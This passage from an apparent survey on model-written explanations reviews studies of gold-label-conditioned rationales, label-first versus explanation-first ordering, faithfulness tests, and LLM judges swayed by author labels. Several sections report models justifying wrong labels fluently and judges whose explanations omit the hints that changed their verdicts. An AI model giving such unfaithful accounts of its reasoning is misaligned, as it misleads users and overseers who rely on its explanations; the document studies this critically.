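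Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the gold label to make the human ratings more reliable. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the label it defended. Other researchers had avoided this problem by rating only the items that the model labelled correctly, but those items are probably easier, which may make the explanations look better than they are. Supplying the gold label let Wiegreffe and colleagues use a representative sample instead. They also hid the other answer choices from the raters and told them to treat the gold label as correct even if they disagreed. This is a sensible way to compare the quality of explanations, but it means that the model doesn't choose the label it explains.

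The quality of GPT-3's explanations depended heavily on the quality of the examples it was given. With examples from CoS-E, it even reproduced the misspelled sentence about rivers that flow "trough" valleys. When Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote the examples themselves, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one in CoS-E 79% of the time and the CoS-E explanation 7% of the time. In comparisons with e-SNLI, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation 41% of the time and the e-SNLI explanation 50% of the time. These are good results for a model given so few examples, but all three raters found the explanation acceptable for only 46% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the inference pairs.

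In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran GPT-3 again without the gold labels to see what it would have answered. It got 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference pairs right. They then compared the explanations for items it had got right with those for items it had got wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, mean acceptability for the commonsense questions was 0.5 in both groups. For the inference pairs, it was −0.1 when GPT-3 had been right and 0.1 when it had been wrong. On the commonsense questions, however, raters found that the explanations supported the answer better when GPT-3 would have chosen it (0.7 against 0.3), as expected.

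GPT-3 failed to pick the gold label on about half of the items, but it explained the gold label on those items as acceptably as the gold labels it did pick. This is probably the clearest sign that justifying a label can be easier than predicting one. Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't ask GPT-3 to explain its own wrong answers, so we can't tell how much worse those explanations would have been. To account for the result, they suggest that GPT-3 may have stored useful facts about answers it didn't choose, or that the method of reading off its prediction may have understated its knowledge.

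Either way, they warn that such explanations could lead people to trust a system more than they should, and they advise against using them in deployed products. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) urges the same caution about models' rationales, citing psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered.

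Researchers have continued to prompt models this way because it is a cheap source of text. *How to Train Your Fact Verifier* (2024) has GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o explain why the evidence supports or refutes a claim, "based on the labeled relationship". *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) has models explain every possible label for an inference pair, as a substitute for collecting explanations from people who disagree. These explanations can help show why entailment, neutral and contradiction are each defensible for the same pair. But because the model will argue for all three labels, none of the explanations is evidence of which one it would have chosen.

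In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of getting explanations from a later version of GPT-3. In one, the model reasoned its way to an answer, and they kept the explanation only if the answer was correct. In the other, they gave the model the correct answer and had it explain that answer. They expected the first kind of explanation to be better where it was available, but a small model learned about equally well from either. With one training method, the small model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 64.05% with the first kind, 64.14% with the second and 63.05% without explanations. Supplying the answer also produced an explanation for every question, including those GPT-3 got wrong.

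### Hard questions in newer models

Recent work on reasoning models starts from the idea that "Why is this the answer?" is easier to answer than "What is the answer?" *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It gave the model the correct answers to 50 difficult questions that the model had got wrong in all eight attempts, and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged the reasoning sound for more than half of the questions.

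One question is which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that it delivers in practice. The correct answer is geothermal. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power, assuming that water is always flowing, and barely considered geothermal. Given the answer, it noted that hydroelectric output varies with place and season, while a geothermal plant can run continuously. Lin and colleagues point out that the model examined both options in more detail instead of merely agreeing with the answer.

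The experiment probably overstates the benefit of giving the model the answer. It used questions that the model had failed eight times, so the score without the answer had to be zero, but the model might have answered some of them correctly on a ninth attempt. A fairer comparison would have given the model one more try without the answer and sent that reasoning to the same judge.

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the answer should help. In the notation used earlier, let $s(e) = p(y^* \mid x, e)$ be the probability that the model gives the gold label after writing rationale $e$, and let $\mu = p(y^* \mid x)$ be its overall probability of giving the gold label. By Bayes' rule,

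$$p(e \mid x, y^*) = \frac{s(e)}{\mu}\, p(e \mid x).$$

Giving the model the label therefore makes a rationale more likely if it leads to that label more often than average, and less likely otherwise. In the invented swing example, the child-and-daughter sentence had a probability of 0.30 without a label, "neutral" followed it with probability 0.8, and the overall probability of "neutral" was 0.3. Once the model is given "neutral", the sentence's probability rises to 0.30 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 0.8. The average of $s$ over all rationales rises as well, from $\mu$ to

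$$\mu + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mu},$$

where the variance is taken over the rationales the model writes without the label. The benefit is largest when the model rarely finds the answer but some of its possible rationales would lead there reliably.

The proof is correct, but $s$ measures only how strongly a rationale points to the gold label, not whether the reasoning is good. The bare statement "This pair is neutral" would have an $s$ close to 1, so its probability would rise by a factor of about 3.3, more than the 2.7 for the sentence that explains something. The formula therefore predicts more label leakage and more templates like those BART-L wrote, as well as better reasoning. It also assumes that a model given the answer in its prompt behaves exactly like the model without it, conditioned on that answer, but a request to explain a known answer may well lead the model to write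 in a different style.

Lin and colleagues had to correct for that difference in style. They prompted the model to write as though it were discovering the answer, without hinting that it had already seen it. The judge also checked for such hints. As a result, a reader can't tell the successful rationales from genuine attempts by looking for phrases such as "since the answer is geothermal".

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, report a similar advantage on mathematics problems. They find that the explanations a model writes when given the correct answer are more elaborate than its ordinary reasoning and contain more correct steps. The size of the benefit probably depends on how much the answer reveals. Lin and colleagues suggest that on their mathematics data the answer mainly exposed errors and stopped the model from overthinking, so its reasoning was much the same with or without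 the answer. A final number may reveal very little about the steps that lead to it, whereas the label "geothermal" identifies which of ten energy sources the model should think about.

Some of the advantage may come from the label being true rather than from its being given. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a model explain why a news claim is true and why it is false, then uses the quality of the two explanations to help decide whether the claim is true. This works because the explanation for the correct side tends to be more informative and sound. Each side also has its own evidence, so better evidence may account for much of the difference. But if true labels are generally easier to defend, a joint model will write worse explanations whenever it predicts wrongly, even if it is as good at explaining as a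 model given the correct label.

Recent models therefore still benefit from being given the label, mainly on questions they would otherwise get wrong. Current frontier models should benefit less than the models of 2020 did on simple inference and commonsense questions, because they make fewer mistakes there. This is still a prediction, since Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and none of these studies repeats the comparison on defeasible inference with a frontier model.

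## Does it help to learn both outputs together, and which should come first?

Learning to explain labels might also make a model better at choosing them, since both tasks often depend on the same facts. In the studies below, the clearest gains in label accuracy came from small models with a few thousand training examples, while a model with over half a million examples gained nothing. Small trained models have usually labelled more accurately when they gave the label first, but at least one large prompted model did better when it explained first.

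### Learning a verdict and its justification together

Camburu and colleagues had good reason to expect that explanations would help. They trained a model to write e-SNLI explanations from the hypothesis alone, and gave its first 100 explanations a total score of 6.83 out of 100. A model that predicted labels from the hypothesis alone got 66 of the same 100 right. The word cues that give away a label are therefore little use for explaining it, so training on explanations should push a model to use both the premise and the hypothesis. But their label-first joint model reached 83.96% accuracy, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier trained only on labels. The joint model may still have relied less on the cues, since doing so would do little to improve accuracy on test pairs that contain the same cues as the training pairs.

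Joint training did slightly better in fact-checking. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used about 12,700 claims from PolitiFact, a website whose journalists rate political claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Each claim comes with a report of about 900 words and a short summary that justifies the rating. The model reads the claim and the report, but not the summary, then predicts the rating and selects four sentences from the report as the justification. Nobody had marked the right sentences, so the researchers trained the model on the ones that overlapped most with the journalist's summary.

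They built three versions from DistilBERT, a small language model: one that only selected sentences, one that only predicted the rating, and one that did both. The joint version computes one set of features for the explanation, $h_E$, and another for the fact-check, $h_F$, then mixes them with learned weights. In simplified form,

$$\tilde h_E = \alpha_{EE} h_E + \alpha_{EF} h_F, \qquad \tilde h_F = \alpha_{FE} h_E + \alpha_{FF} h_F.$$

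The joint model uses $\tilde h_E$ to select sentences and $\tilde h_F$ to predict the rating. Neither output is an input to the other, so the model is neither label-first nor explanation-first. The gold label is never an input either, although the journalists knew their own ratings when they wrote the summaries.

| Measure | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, macro F1 (higher is better) | 0.313 | 0.323 |
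| Overlap with human summary, ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | 35.70 | 35.13 |
| Overlap with human summary, ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | 13.51 | 12.90 |
| Human rank for coverage (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Human rank for avoiding redundancy (lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Human rank for avoiding contradiction (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Human rank overall (lower is better) | 2.03 | 1.90 |

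Macro F1 averages the model's performance over the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. The joint model gained one point, which could easily be chance on 1,255 test claims. Joint training made the justifications slightly worse, as measured by the words and phrases they shared with the journalists' summaries.

The human evaluation mostly favoured the joint model. For 40 claims, three annotators ranked the two models' justifications alongside the journalist's own summary. Their rankings put the joint model ahead of the separate model for coverage and overall quality, though one annotator preferred the separate model overall. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In another test, annotators judged whether a claim was true or false from the justification alone. Both annotators were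 right for 30% of the joint model's justifications and 24% of the separate model's, a difference of about five justifications. They were both right for 40% of the journalists' summaries.

One claim shows how a justification can lose word overlap and still improve. A politician had said that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary mostly repeated this, and so did the sentences selected by the separate model, which scored well for overlap. The joint model included a sentence reporting that 699,924 of the trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that joint training led the model to select the information needed to check the claim, even where the summary used different words. Only the overlap score indicates that joint training harmed the justifications, while support for an improvement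 comes from a small evaluation with little agreement among raters.

### Transfer to new datasets

Few fact-checking datasets include explanations, so it would be useful if a joint model trained on one dataset could work on others. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* by training about 700 versions of two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to write a label and then an explanation. The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia facts with explanations by GPT-3. The researchers then tested the models on 19 other datasets: nine for inference, six for fact-checking and four for spotting invented details in summaries.

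Models trained on at most 128 examples per label did about as well on the new datasets as models trained on a full source dataset. T5 hardly improved with more examples, probably because its earlier training had included other inference datasets. The source of the examples mattered more than how the researchers selected them, and models trained on e-FEVER predicted labels better on average than those trained on e-SNLI.

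Models that labelled more accurately also tended to explain better. Yang and colleagues measured explanation quality with an acceptability score, which came from a model trained to predict whether people would accept an explanation. Of the four automatic measures they tried, this score agreed best with human ratings. The order of the outputs may explain much of this link. All of these models give the label first, so a wrong label usually leads to an explanation for the wrong verdict, which people are less likely to accept. The researchers also used an acceptability model to filter the training examples for some versions, which may have given those versions an advantage on a similar score.

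The comparison can't show whether learning to explain improved label prediction, because the baselines were also joint models. Yang and colleagues do cite earlier work in which joint training made models rely less on misleading cues when training data was scarce. The hypothesis-only experiment on e-SNLI gives reason to expect this benefit, which ordinary test accuracy would not reveal.

More recent fact-checking systems link the verdict and explanation explicitly instead of relying on a shared loss to connect them. Sun uses highlights, which mark the parts of the input that most affected a prediction, to generate explanations of why a fact-checking model is uncertain. The fake-news detector by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, bases its verdict partly on its explanations.

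### The two orders on e-SNLI

In an early study, Camburu and colleagues compared the two orders. Their label-first model, PredictAndExplain, encodes the premise and hypothesis, predicts a label, and generates an explanation that begins with that label. Their explanation-first system, ExplainThenPredict, is a pipeline rather than a joint model. It generates an explanation without any label, and a separate network then predicts the label from the explanation alone.

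| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | Version chosen for | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictAndExplain | 83.96% | 34.68% | label accuracy | no |
| ExplainThenPredict | 81.59% | 49.8% | fit to human explanations | no |
| ExplainThenPredict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | fit to human explanations | yes |

Putting the explanation first raises the share of good explanations from 34.68% to 49.8% when neither model uses attention, which lets a model focus on particular words of the input as it writes. This is the fair comparison of order, because Camburu and colleagues didn't build a label-first model with attention. Adding attention to the explanation-first model raises the share by more than 14 points, to nearly double the label-first figure. The explanation-first model with attention is about two points less accurate at predicting labels than the label-first model.

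Even those two models differ in more than order. The researchers trained several versions of each, then kept the label-first version with the best label accuracy and the explanation-first version with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the words of the human explanations. They acknowledge that this difference in selection helps explain the label-first model's low score. The label-first model also had a smaller explanation generator, with an internal size of 512 against 1,024, and its training had to balance labels against explanations, while the explanation-first generator trained on explanations alone.

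The perplexity scores suggest that these differences mattered. Knowing the label should make a human explanation easier to predict, or at least no harder. But the label-first model had a higher perplexity (10.58) than the explanation-first model (8.95), which received no label. Some of the gap might come from wrong labels, if the researchers used predicted labels to compute the score. More likely, the label-first model was worse at generating explanations.

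The percentages of correct explanations aren't calculated over the same number of items either. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items by hand for each system. For the label-first model, they counted only the 80 items it labeled correctly, reasoning that an explanation for a wrong label can't be correct. Out of all 100 items, it would score about 28%, which widens the gap with the explanation-first model from 15 points to 22. Even the wider gap is a rough estimate because the sample is so small.

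One pair shows how each system could fail. The hypothesis was that someone was posing for a picture, and the premise mentioned that the person was facing the camera. The label-first model missed this detail, chose "neutral" and gave a reasonable explanation for that label. The explanation-first model chose the correct label, entailment, but its explanation covered only one of the three points it needed. The version with attention picked out the right evidence, but its explanation was that standing and facing a camera was not enough to conclude that someone was posing.

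Camburu and colleagues conclude that when an explanation-first system gets the label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. Their figures weaken this conclusion. The system without attention labelled about 82% of pairs correctly, but its explanations scored only about 50%. In roughly three cases out of ten, the second network recovered the correct label from a wrong or incomplete explanation, which label leakage makes possible.

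### Order in prompted models

A prompted model puts the label and explanation in the same order as the worked examples in its prompt, so researchers can change the order without training. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tried both orders on four models, using 250 test items for each of three tasks. On e-SNLI, three of the models were more accurate with the label first. InstructGPT, for example, scored 59.4% with the label first, 41.8% with the explanation first and 56.8% with no explanations. The most capable model, text-davinci-002, scored higher with the explanation first (75.6%) than with the label first (69.4%). On questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, all four models did better with the explanation first.

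The explanation probably contributes something different in each task. When a question combines two facts, the explanation states them one at a time, and the model can use them to reach the answer. On e-SNLI, a model that explains first still has to choose a label before it has written anything useful.

The third task used questions about invented passages. For example, if Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, who hangs out with a student? The passages followed fixed rules, so Ye and Durrett could check automatically whether each explanation was true to the passage and whether it supported the answer. Each cell gives the percentage for explanation-first, then for label-first.

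| Model | Correct answers | Explanations true to the passage | Explanations that support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30.0 / 39.6 | 77.2 / 64.0 | 47.2 / 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 46.8 / 52.4 | 59.2 / 52.4 | 64.8 / 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 / 54.8 | 72.8 / 51.6 | 64.8 / 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.0 / 81.6 | 91.6 / 83.2 | 85.2 / 96.4 |

All four models wrote more truthful explanations when they explained first, and explanations that fitted the answer better when they answered first. This would make sense if label-first models often misstate facts to support an answer they have already given. When the models explained first, they often gave an answer that their explanation didn't support. In an example from the two-paragraph questions, InstructGPT correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then named Atzerodt as the older man. The trade-off didn't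 hold on every task, however, because InstructGPT's explanations on the two-paragraph questions were both more truthful and a better fit with the answer when they came first.

Adding explanations after the labels could still change the labels. GPT-3's accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 43.3% without explanations to 48.7% when it wrote the label before an explanation. The model's own explanation can't have caused this because it came after the label, so the explanations in the worked examples must have, as Ye and Durrett point out.

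Newer models still benefit from such examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested four instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks and found that explanations in the prompt often improved accuracy on classification tasks. The effect on mathematics depended more on the model and on who or what wrote the explanations. Swapping explanations between examples suggested that part of the benefit comes from each explanation matching its question.

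For the worked examples, Dhaini and colleagues chose questions the model had previously got wrong and had it explain the correct answers. The model's original explanations for its wrong answers helped less on average when used as examples. An explanation generated from the correct label can therefore be the better teaching example, even though the model didn't choose that label.

### Swapping the order for questions about images

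Two studies from 2026 compare the orders in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, gave two models the same instructions and changed only whether the answer or the rationale came first. Without further training, the effect of order was sometimes large but had no consistent direction. On a version of e-SNLI with photos as premises, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.2 on contradictions when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.4 and 75.6, so it did better by answering first. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many contradictions a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.)

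Order can have a large effect without either order leading to better reasoning. In another task, the model sees a caption and two images and chooses the image that fits. When the first image was correct, Qwen chose it 71.5% of the time if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second image was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. The averages are 63.5% and 62.5%, so changing the order mostly changed which image the model tended to pick. Explaining first also produced more answers in the wrong format, such as a new caption instead of a choice, which may account for some of the differences in accuracy.

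Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness. They reason that if an explanation reflects how the model decides, moving it shouldn't change the answer. LLaVA's results show the weakness of this measure. On one part of the image task, its answers agreed across the two orders 98.7% of the time, but only 0.8% of them were correct, because it nearly always chose the first image regardless of its explanation. Disagreement is also doubtful evidence of unfaithfulness, since a rationale that guides the answer could well lead to a different answer from the one the model would give without it.

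*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct test, because the researchers changed the image and checked whether the explanation mentioned what had affected the answer. They took about 5,300 test items, which share about 3,400 different images, and used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from the image in each item. They then recorded how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed:

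$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| p_k - p'_k \right|,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original image and $p'_k$ is its probability for the edited one. The score is the correlation, across items, between this shift and whether the model's explanation of either image mentioned the object. A high score means that a model tends to mention objects that affect its answer and leave out objects that don't.

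The researchers tested eight models on two datasets, and label-first explanations scored higher in all 16 comparisons. The average correlations were 0.303 for label-first and 0.200 for explanation-first on questions needing general knowledge, and 0.264 and 0.129 on photo-based inference. The advantage was nearly as large when the researchers kept only the items for which both orders gave the same answer, and it remained when they dropped the instruction to think step by step. This counts against the common view that an explanation written after the answer must be a worse guide to it. But even the better scores are low, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

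Part of the difference may come from the measurement. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce the images for 500 items without removing anything, then tested Qwen3.5-9B on them. The average shift was 0.035 with the answer first and 0.079 with the explanation first. Explanation-first answers were less stable even when the content of the image stayed the same, probably because small changes in the written reasoning carried over to the answer. Removing an object produced average shifts of 0.096 with the answer first and 0.138 with the explanation first, so more than half of the explanation-first shift could appear without any removal. This noise lowers the correlation even when the explanation tracks the evidence well. A fairer test would run each image several times and average the probabilities before calculating the shift.

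The test also checks only whether an explanation mentions the object, so a model could name the backpack, describe its role in the answer wrongly, and still get credit. When the researchers changed an object's colour instead of removing it, label-first did better in only 11 of the 16 comparisons, although these used much smaller samples.

Some changes of order make little difference. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked models for a label, a few words copied from the input as evidence, and an explanation, then moved the explanation ahead of the evidence. The models mostly copied the same words in both orders, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87 according to the paper's appendix and 0.78 according to its main text. (Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so 1 means the sets are identical.)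 The label came first both times, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model should explain before it answers.

The language of the explanation had a much larger effect on the evidence. On Hindi inference items, hiding the evidence Qwen2.5-7B had copied changed its label 72% of the time when it explained in Hindi, compared with 46% when it explained in English. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the model reads the instruction about language before it writes anything, so the instruction can affect the whole output. A request for an explanation could affect the label in the same way, even if the explanation comes last.

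### Why a rationale can help after the label

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that explanations helped small models most when they came after the answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations helped because a model reasons through them. The study used distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale for it, so the training rationales were gold-conditioned. The researchers trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B as students, each on three sets of commonsense and science questions.

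Rationales improved accuracy whether they came before or after the label, but they helped more after it in all nine combinations of student and dataset, by half a point to nine points. The table averages the nine results for each kind of training text.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then label | 69.9% |
| Label, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 32.7% |
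| Label, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |
| Label, then 15 key words from the rationale | 74.2% |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 64.8% |

A student trained with the label first could stop after the label at test time and score the same, so generating the rationale can't have helped it choose the label. The benefit must have come from training, where the label and the rationale share parameters. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. To predict words such as "strength" and "throw" after the label, the student has to connect bodybuilders with strength and strength with throwing. Those connections are also useful for choosing the label.

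This would explain why the order of a rationale's words hardly matters when the rationale follows the label. Even out of order, "strength" and "throw" show the student which ideas are relevant. Wadhwa and colleagues found the 15 key words by measuring how much each word of a rationale influenced a model's prediction of the label, and these did slightly better than the full rationales. Words that only resembled the label didn't help, so the words have to connect the question to the answer. Extra computation doesn't account for the benefit either. Putting filler tokens before the label improved GPT-2, but never by as much as real rationales.

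When the rationale comes first, its quality matters far more, because the student has to write one before it can answer. Students trained on shuffled rationales produced jumbled text and then had to base their answers on it. Even with coherent training rationales, a small model's own rationales will contain mistakes that can mislead it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the teacher knew the answers and sometimes stated them at the start of its rationales. Its rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because". A student that copies this pattern chooses its answer before it reasons, even though the official label comes last.

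The shuffling result means that better label accuracy in a joint model is no evidence that its explanations are faithful. Rationales with their words shuffled improved the labels almost as much as coherent ones did, though they explain nothing to a reader. A joint model that labels more accurately than a label-only one may have learned useful associations from the explanations without following their reasoning.

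Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so a rationale that the model writes after its answer can't help in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier work in which large prompted models did about as well when they explained after answering as when they didn't explain. Those models could write useful reasoning, but it helped only when it came before the answer.

The advantage of putting the label first in training may extend to somewhat larger models. Liang and colleagues also trained their two 7-billion-parameter models on gold-conditioned rationales, using both orders for every example. On photo-based inference, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher for every label when they answered first. On the other two tasks, neither order was consistently better. By the chain rule, the two orders can describe the same distribution, and both were trained on the same examples. Even so, Qwen's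 answers on the inference task changed with the order for 6% to 14% of pairs, depending on the label.

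## What happens to the explanation when the stated label is changed?

If an explanation depends only on the input, it should stay the same when the label shown to the model changes. Researchers test this by changing only the label in the prompt, from $y$ to $y'$, and comparing the two explanations for the same input $x$. Any difference beyond random variation comes from the label.

The meaning of a change in the explanation depends on the model's task. A justify-only model learns $p(e \mid x, y)$, so it is supposed to follow the label, and a good one will write different text for "entailment" and "neutral". Changing the label then tests how readily the model can justify a label, right or wrong. When the model has to predict the label itself, a label in the prompt is only a hint, or a detail that shouldn't matter at all. Researchers can then check whether the prediction changed and whether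 the explanation mentions the hint. If the hint changed the prediction but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation leaves out part of the cause, even if the rest is sensible.

### An explanation for every possible label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, built a system that argues for all three inference labels before it chooses one. They sorted the e-SNLI training explanations by gold label and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each group, so one copy saw only explanations of entailment, another only of contradiction and another only of neutral. Given a new pair, each copy writes an explanation for its own label. A classifier then reads the premise and hypothesis with each explanation and gives it a score. If $G_y$ is the generator for label $y$ and $s$ is the score,

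$$e_y = G_y(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \, s(x, e_y).$$

The system outputs the winning label with its explanation. It never receives the gold label at test time, although the people who wrote its training explanations did.

The generators can produce an argument for almost any conclusion, even a false one. In one pair, two men are racing bicycles, and the hypothesis is that a few people are catching fish. The correct label is contradiction, but the entailment generator produced the explanation "Two men are a few people, and catching fish is a form of competition." For a pair in which a child touches a plane's propeller and the hypothesis mentions a ball, it produced "A propeller is a type of ball." These errors are easy to spot because fishing and propellers are familiar. An equally fluent false premise about medicine or law would be much harder to catch.

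Kumar and Talukdar compared NILE with two alternatives. One was their own version of the e-SNLI pipeline, which writes a single explanation and predicts the label from it. The other chose the label from the premise and hypothesis alone, then used the explanation from NILE's generator for that label. They trained all three on e-SNLI and also tested them on MNLI, which has more varied text. Human annotators judged the explanations for 100 pairs from each dataset.

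| System | Label accuracy, SNLI | Correct explanations per 100, SNLI | Label accuracy, MNLI | Correct explanations per 100, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from one explanation | 86.2% | 71.2 | 56.1% | 22.7 |
| NILE | 90.7% | 82.4 | 72.9% | 45.7 |
| Label first, matching explanation added | 91.5% | 81.4 | 79.3% | 47.7 |

The system had already chosen the labels before it produced the explanations in the bottom row, so those explanations can't have affected the labels. Annotators still accepted them about as often as NILE's. Kumar and Talukdar therefore separately checked whether the explanations contributed to the labels.

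They first removed the explanations at test time. NILE's accuracy fell to 33.8%, about the same as guessing, but this was inevitable because its classifier scores all three labels equally when it has no explanations. A variant that read the three explanations as one string had learned to ignore them, so its accuracy only fell from 91.7% to 91.2%.

In a second check, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from a different premise-hypothesis pair. An early version of NILE still got 88.1% of labels right, down from 91.6%. It was probably using the style of each explanation to identify which label it supported, then predicting the label from the premise and hypothesis alone. To prevent this, they added training examples in which the right explanation had to outscore explanations for the same label from other pairs. With this training, the swap reduced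 accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%.

The final version of NILE clearly depends on explanations that match the pair, but it may not depend on their reasoning. A swapped explanation usually mentions different people and objects, and the classifier could reject it for that alone. A harder test would change the logic while keeping most of the words, for example by changing "child does not imply daughter" to "child implies daughter". Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that they designed the system to pass their check and that it may have learned other shortcuts.

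### Judges that see who wrote a text

Language models often judge which of two texts is better and explain why. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choose the better of two summaries of a document or call a tie. Each summary carried a label naming its supposed author, either a language model or an older system that extracts sentences. These are not gold labels, because they identify an author rather than the better summary. They could still act as strong hints to a judge that associates language models with better summaries.

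In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so a good judge should rarely have a preference. The experiment had five conditions. The judge saw no labels in the blind condition, the correct labels in truth, and swapped labels in flip. When one model wrote both summaries, even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of them. In placebo, the summaries carried official-looking badges with no useful information. In reveal-after, the judge decided with the swapped labels, then saw the correct ones and could revise its verdict.

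Tapwal and colleagues tried each condition with three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. The criteria prompt tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The evidence-first prompt, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, is their proposed remedy. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It must then score the summaries and choose between them using only those notes, which it can't change.

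The table averages the results for the five judges.

| Labels shown | Direct: chose summary 1 | Criteria: chose summary 1 | Criteria: tie | Evidence first: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 50.6% | 14.5% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| Truth | 92.2% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 88.7% |
| Flip | 86.2% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 88.7% |
| Placebo | 75.8% | 57.7% | 15.8% | 88.6% |

Labels had a large effect on the verdicts except with the evidence-first prompt. It is less clear that the content of the labels caused this effect. If the judges had favoured whichever summary was credited to a language model, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but they chose summary 1 nearly as often as before. The main text describes this result as resistance to misleading labels, while the appendix describes it as strong influence from them, and the two differ on which summary the swapped labels favour.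 Perhaps any label made the judges more likely to pick summary 1.

To see whether the explanation changes when the verdict doesn't, Tapwal and colleagues took the items on which a judge reached the same verdict with and without labels. They turned both explanations into vectors that represent their meaning and measured the distance between them:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{label}}, e_{\text{blind}})}{2}.$$

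A drift of 0 means the explanations are equivalent, and 1 means their vectors point in opposite directions. The average drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge, which Tapwal and colleagues take as evidence of substantial rewriting.

These figures are too high to believe. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, so the two explanations would have to be less similar than unrelated texts, which score about 0.5 on this scale. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have a good deal in common. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text in another experiment, drift with the direct prompt was only 0.14 to 0.18, which is much more plausible. They may have calculated the larger figures differently.

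Tapwal and colleagues also measured how often an explanation with an unchanged verdict leaned towards the label's description of the favoured author. The share was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.10 for the other three models. An explanation with no leaning could fall on either side, so 0.43 isn't obviously high, and there is no blind figure for comparison. They acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and no variation between repeated runs.

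The evidence-first prompt has stronger support because the difference in verdicts is so large. When the correct labels appeared after the swapped ones, judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the direct prompt and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first prompt. The criteria prompt did no better than the direct one, so thinking about reasons before deciding wasn't enough. However, the judge can still see the labels while writing its notes, so they could influence which passages it quotes. The evidence-first prompt also works mainly by producing ties, which are the right answer for these summaries. The case for it would be more convincing if judges could also use it to find the better summary when there is one.

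Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, give clearer evidence that explanations leave out the label. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative pieces. In one experiment, the researchers described one text in the prompt as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the descriptions. The judges had to give their choice before a concise reason, so these explanations are label-first.

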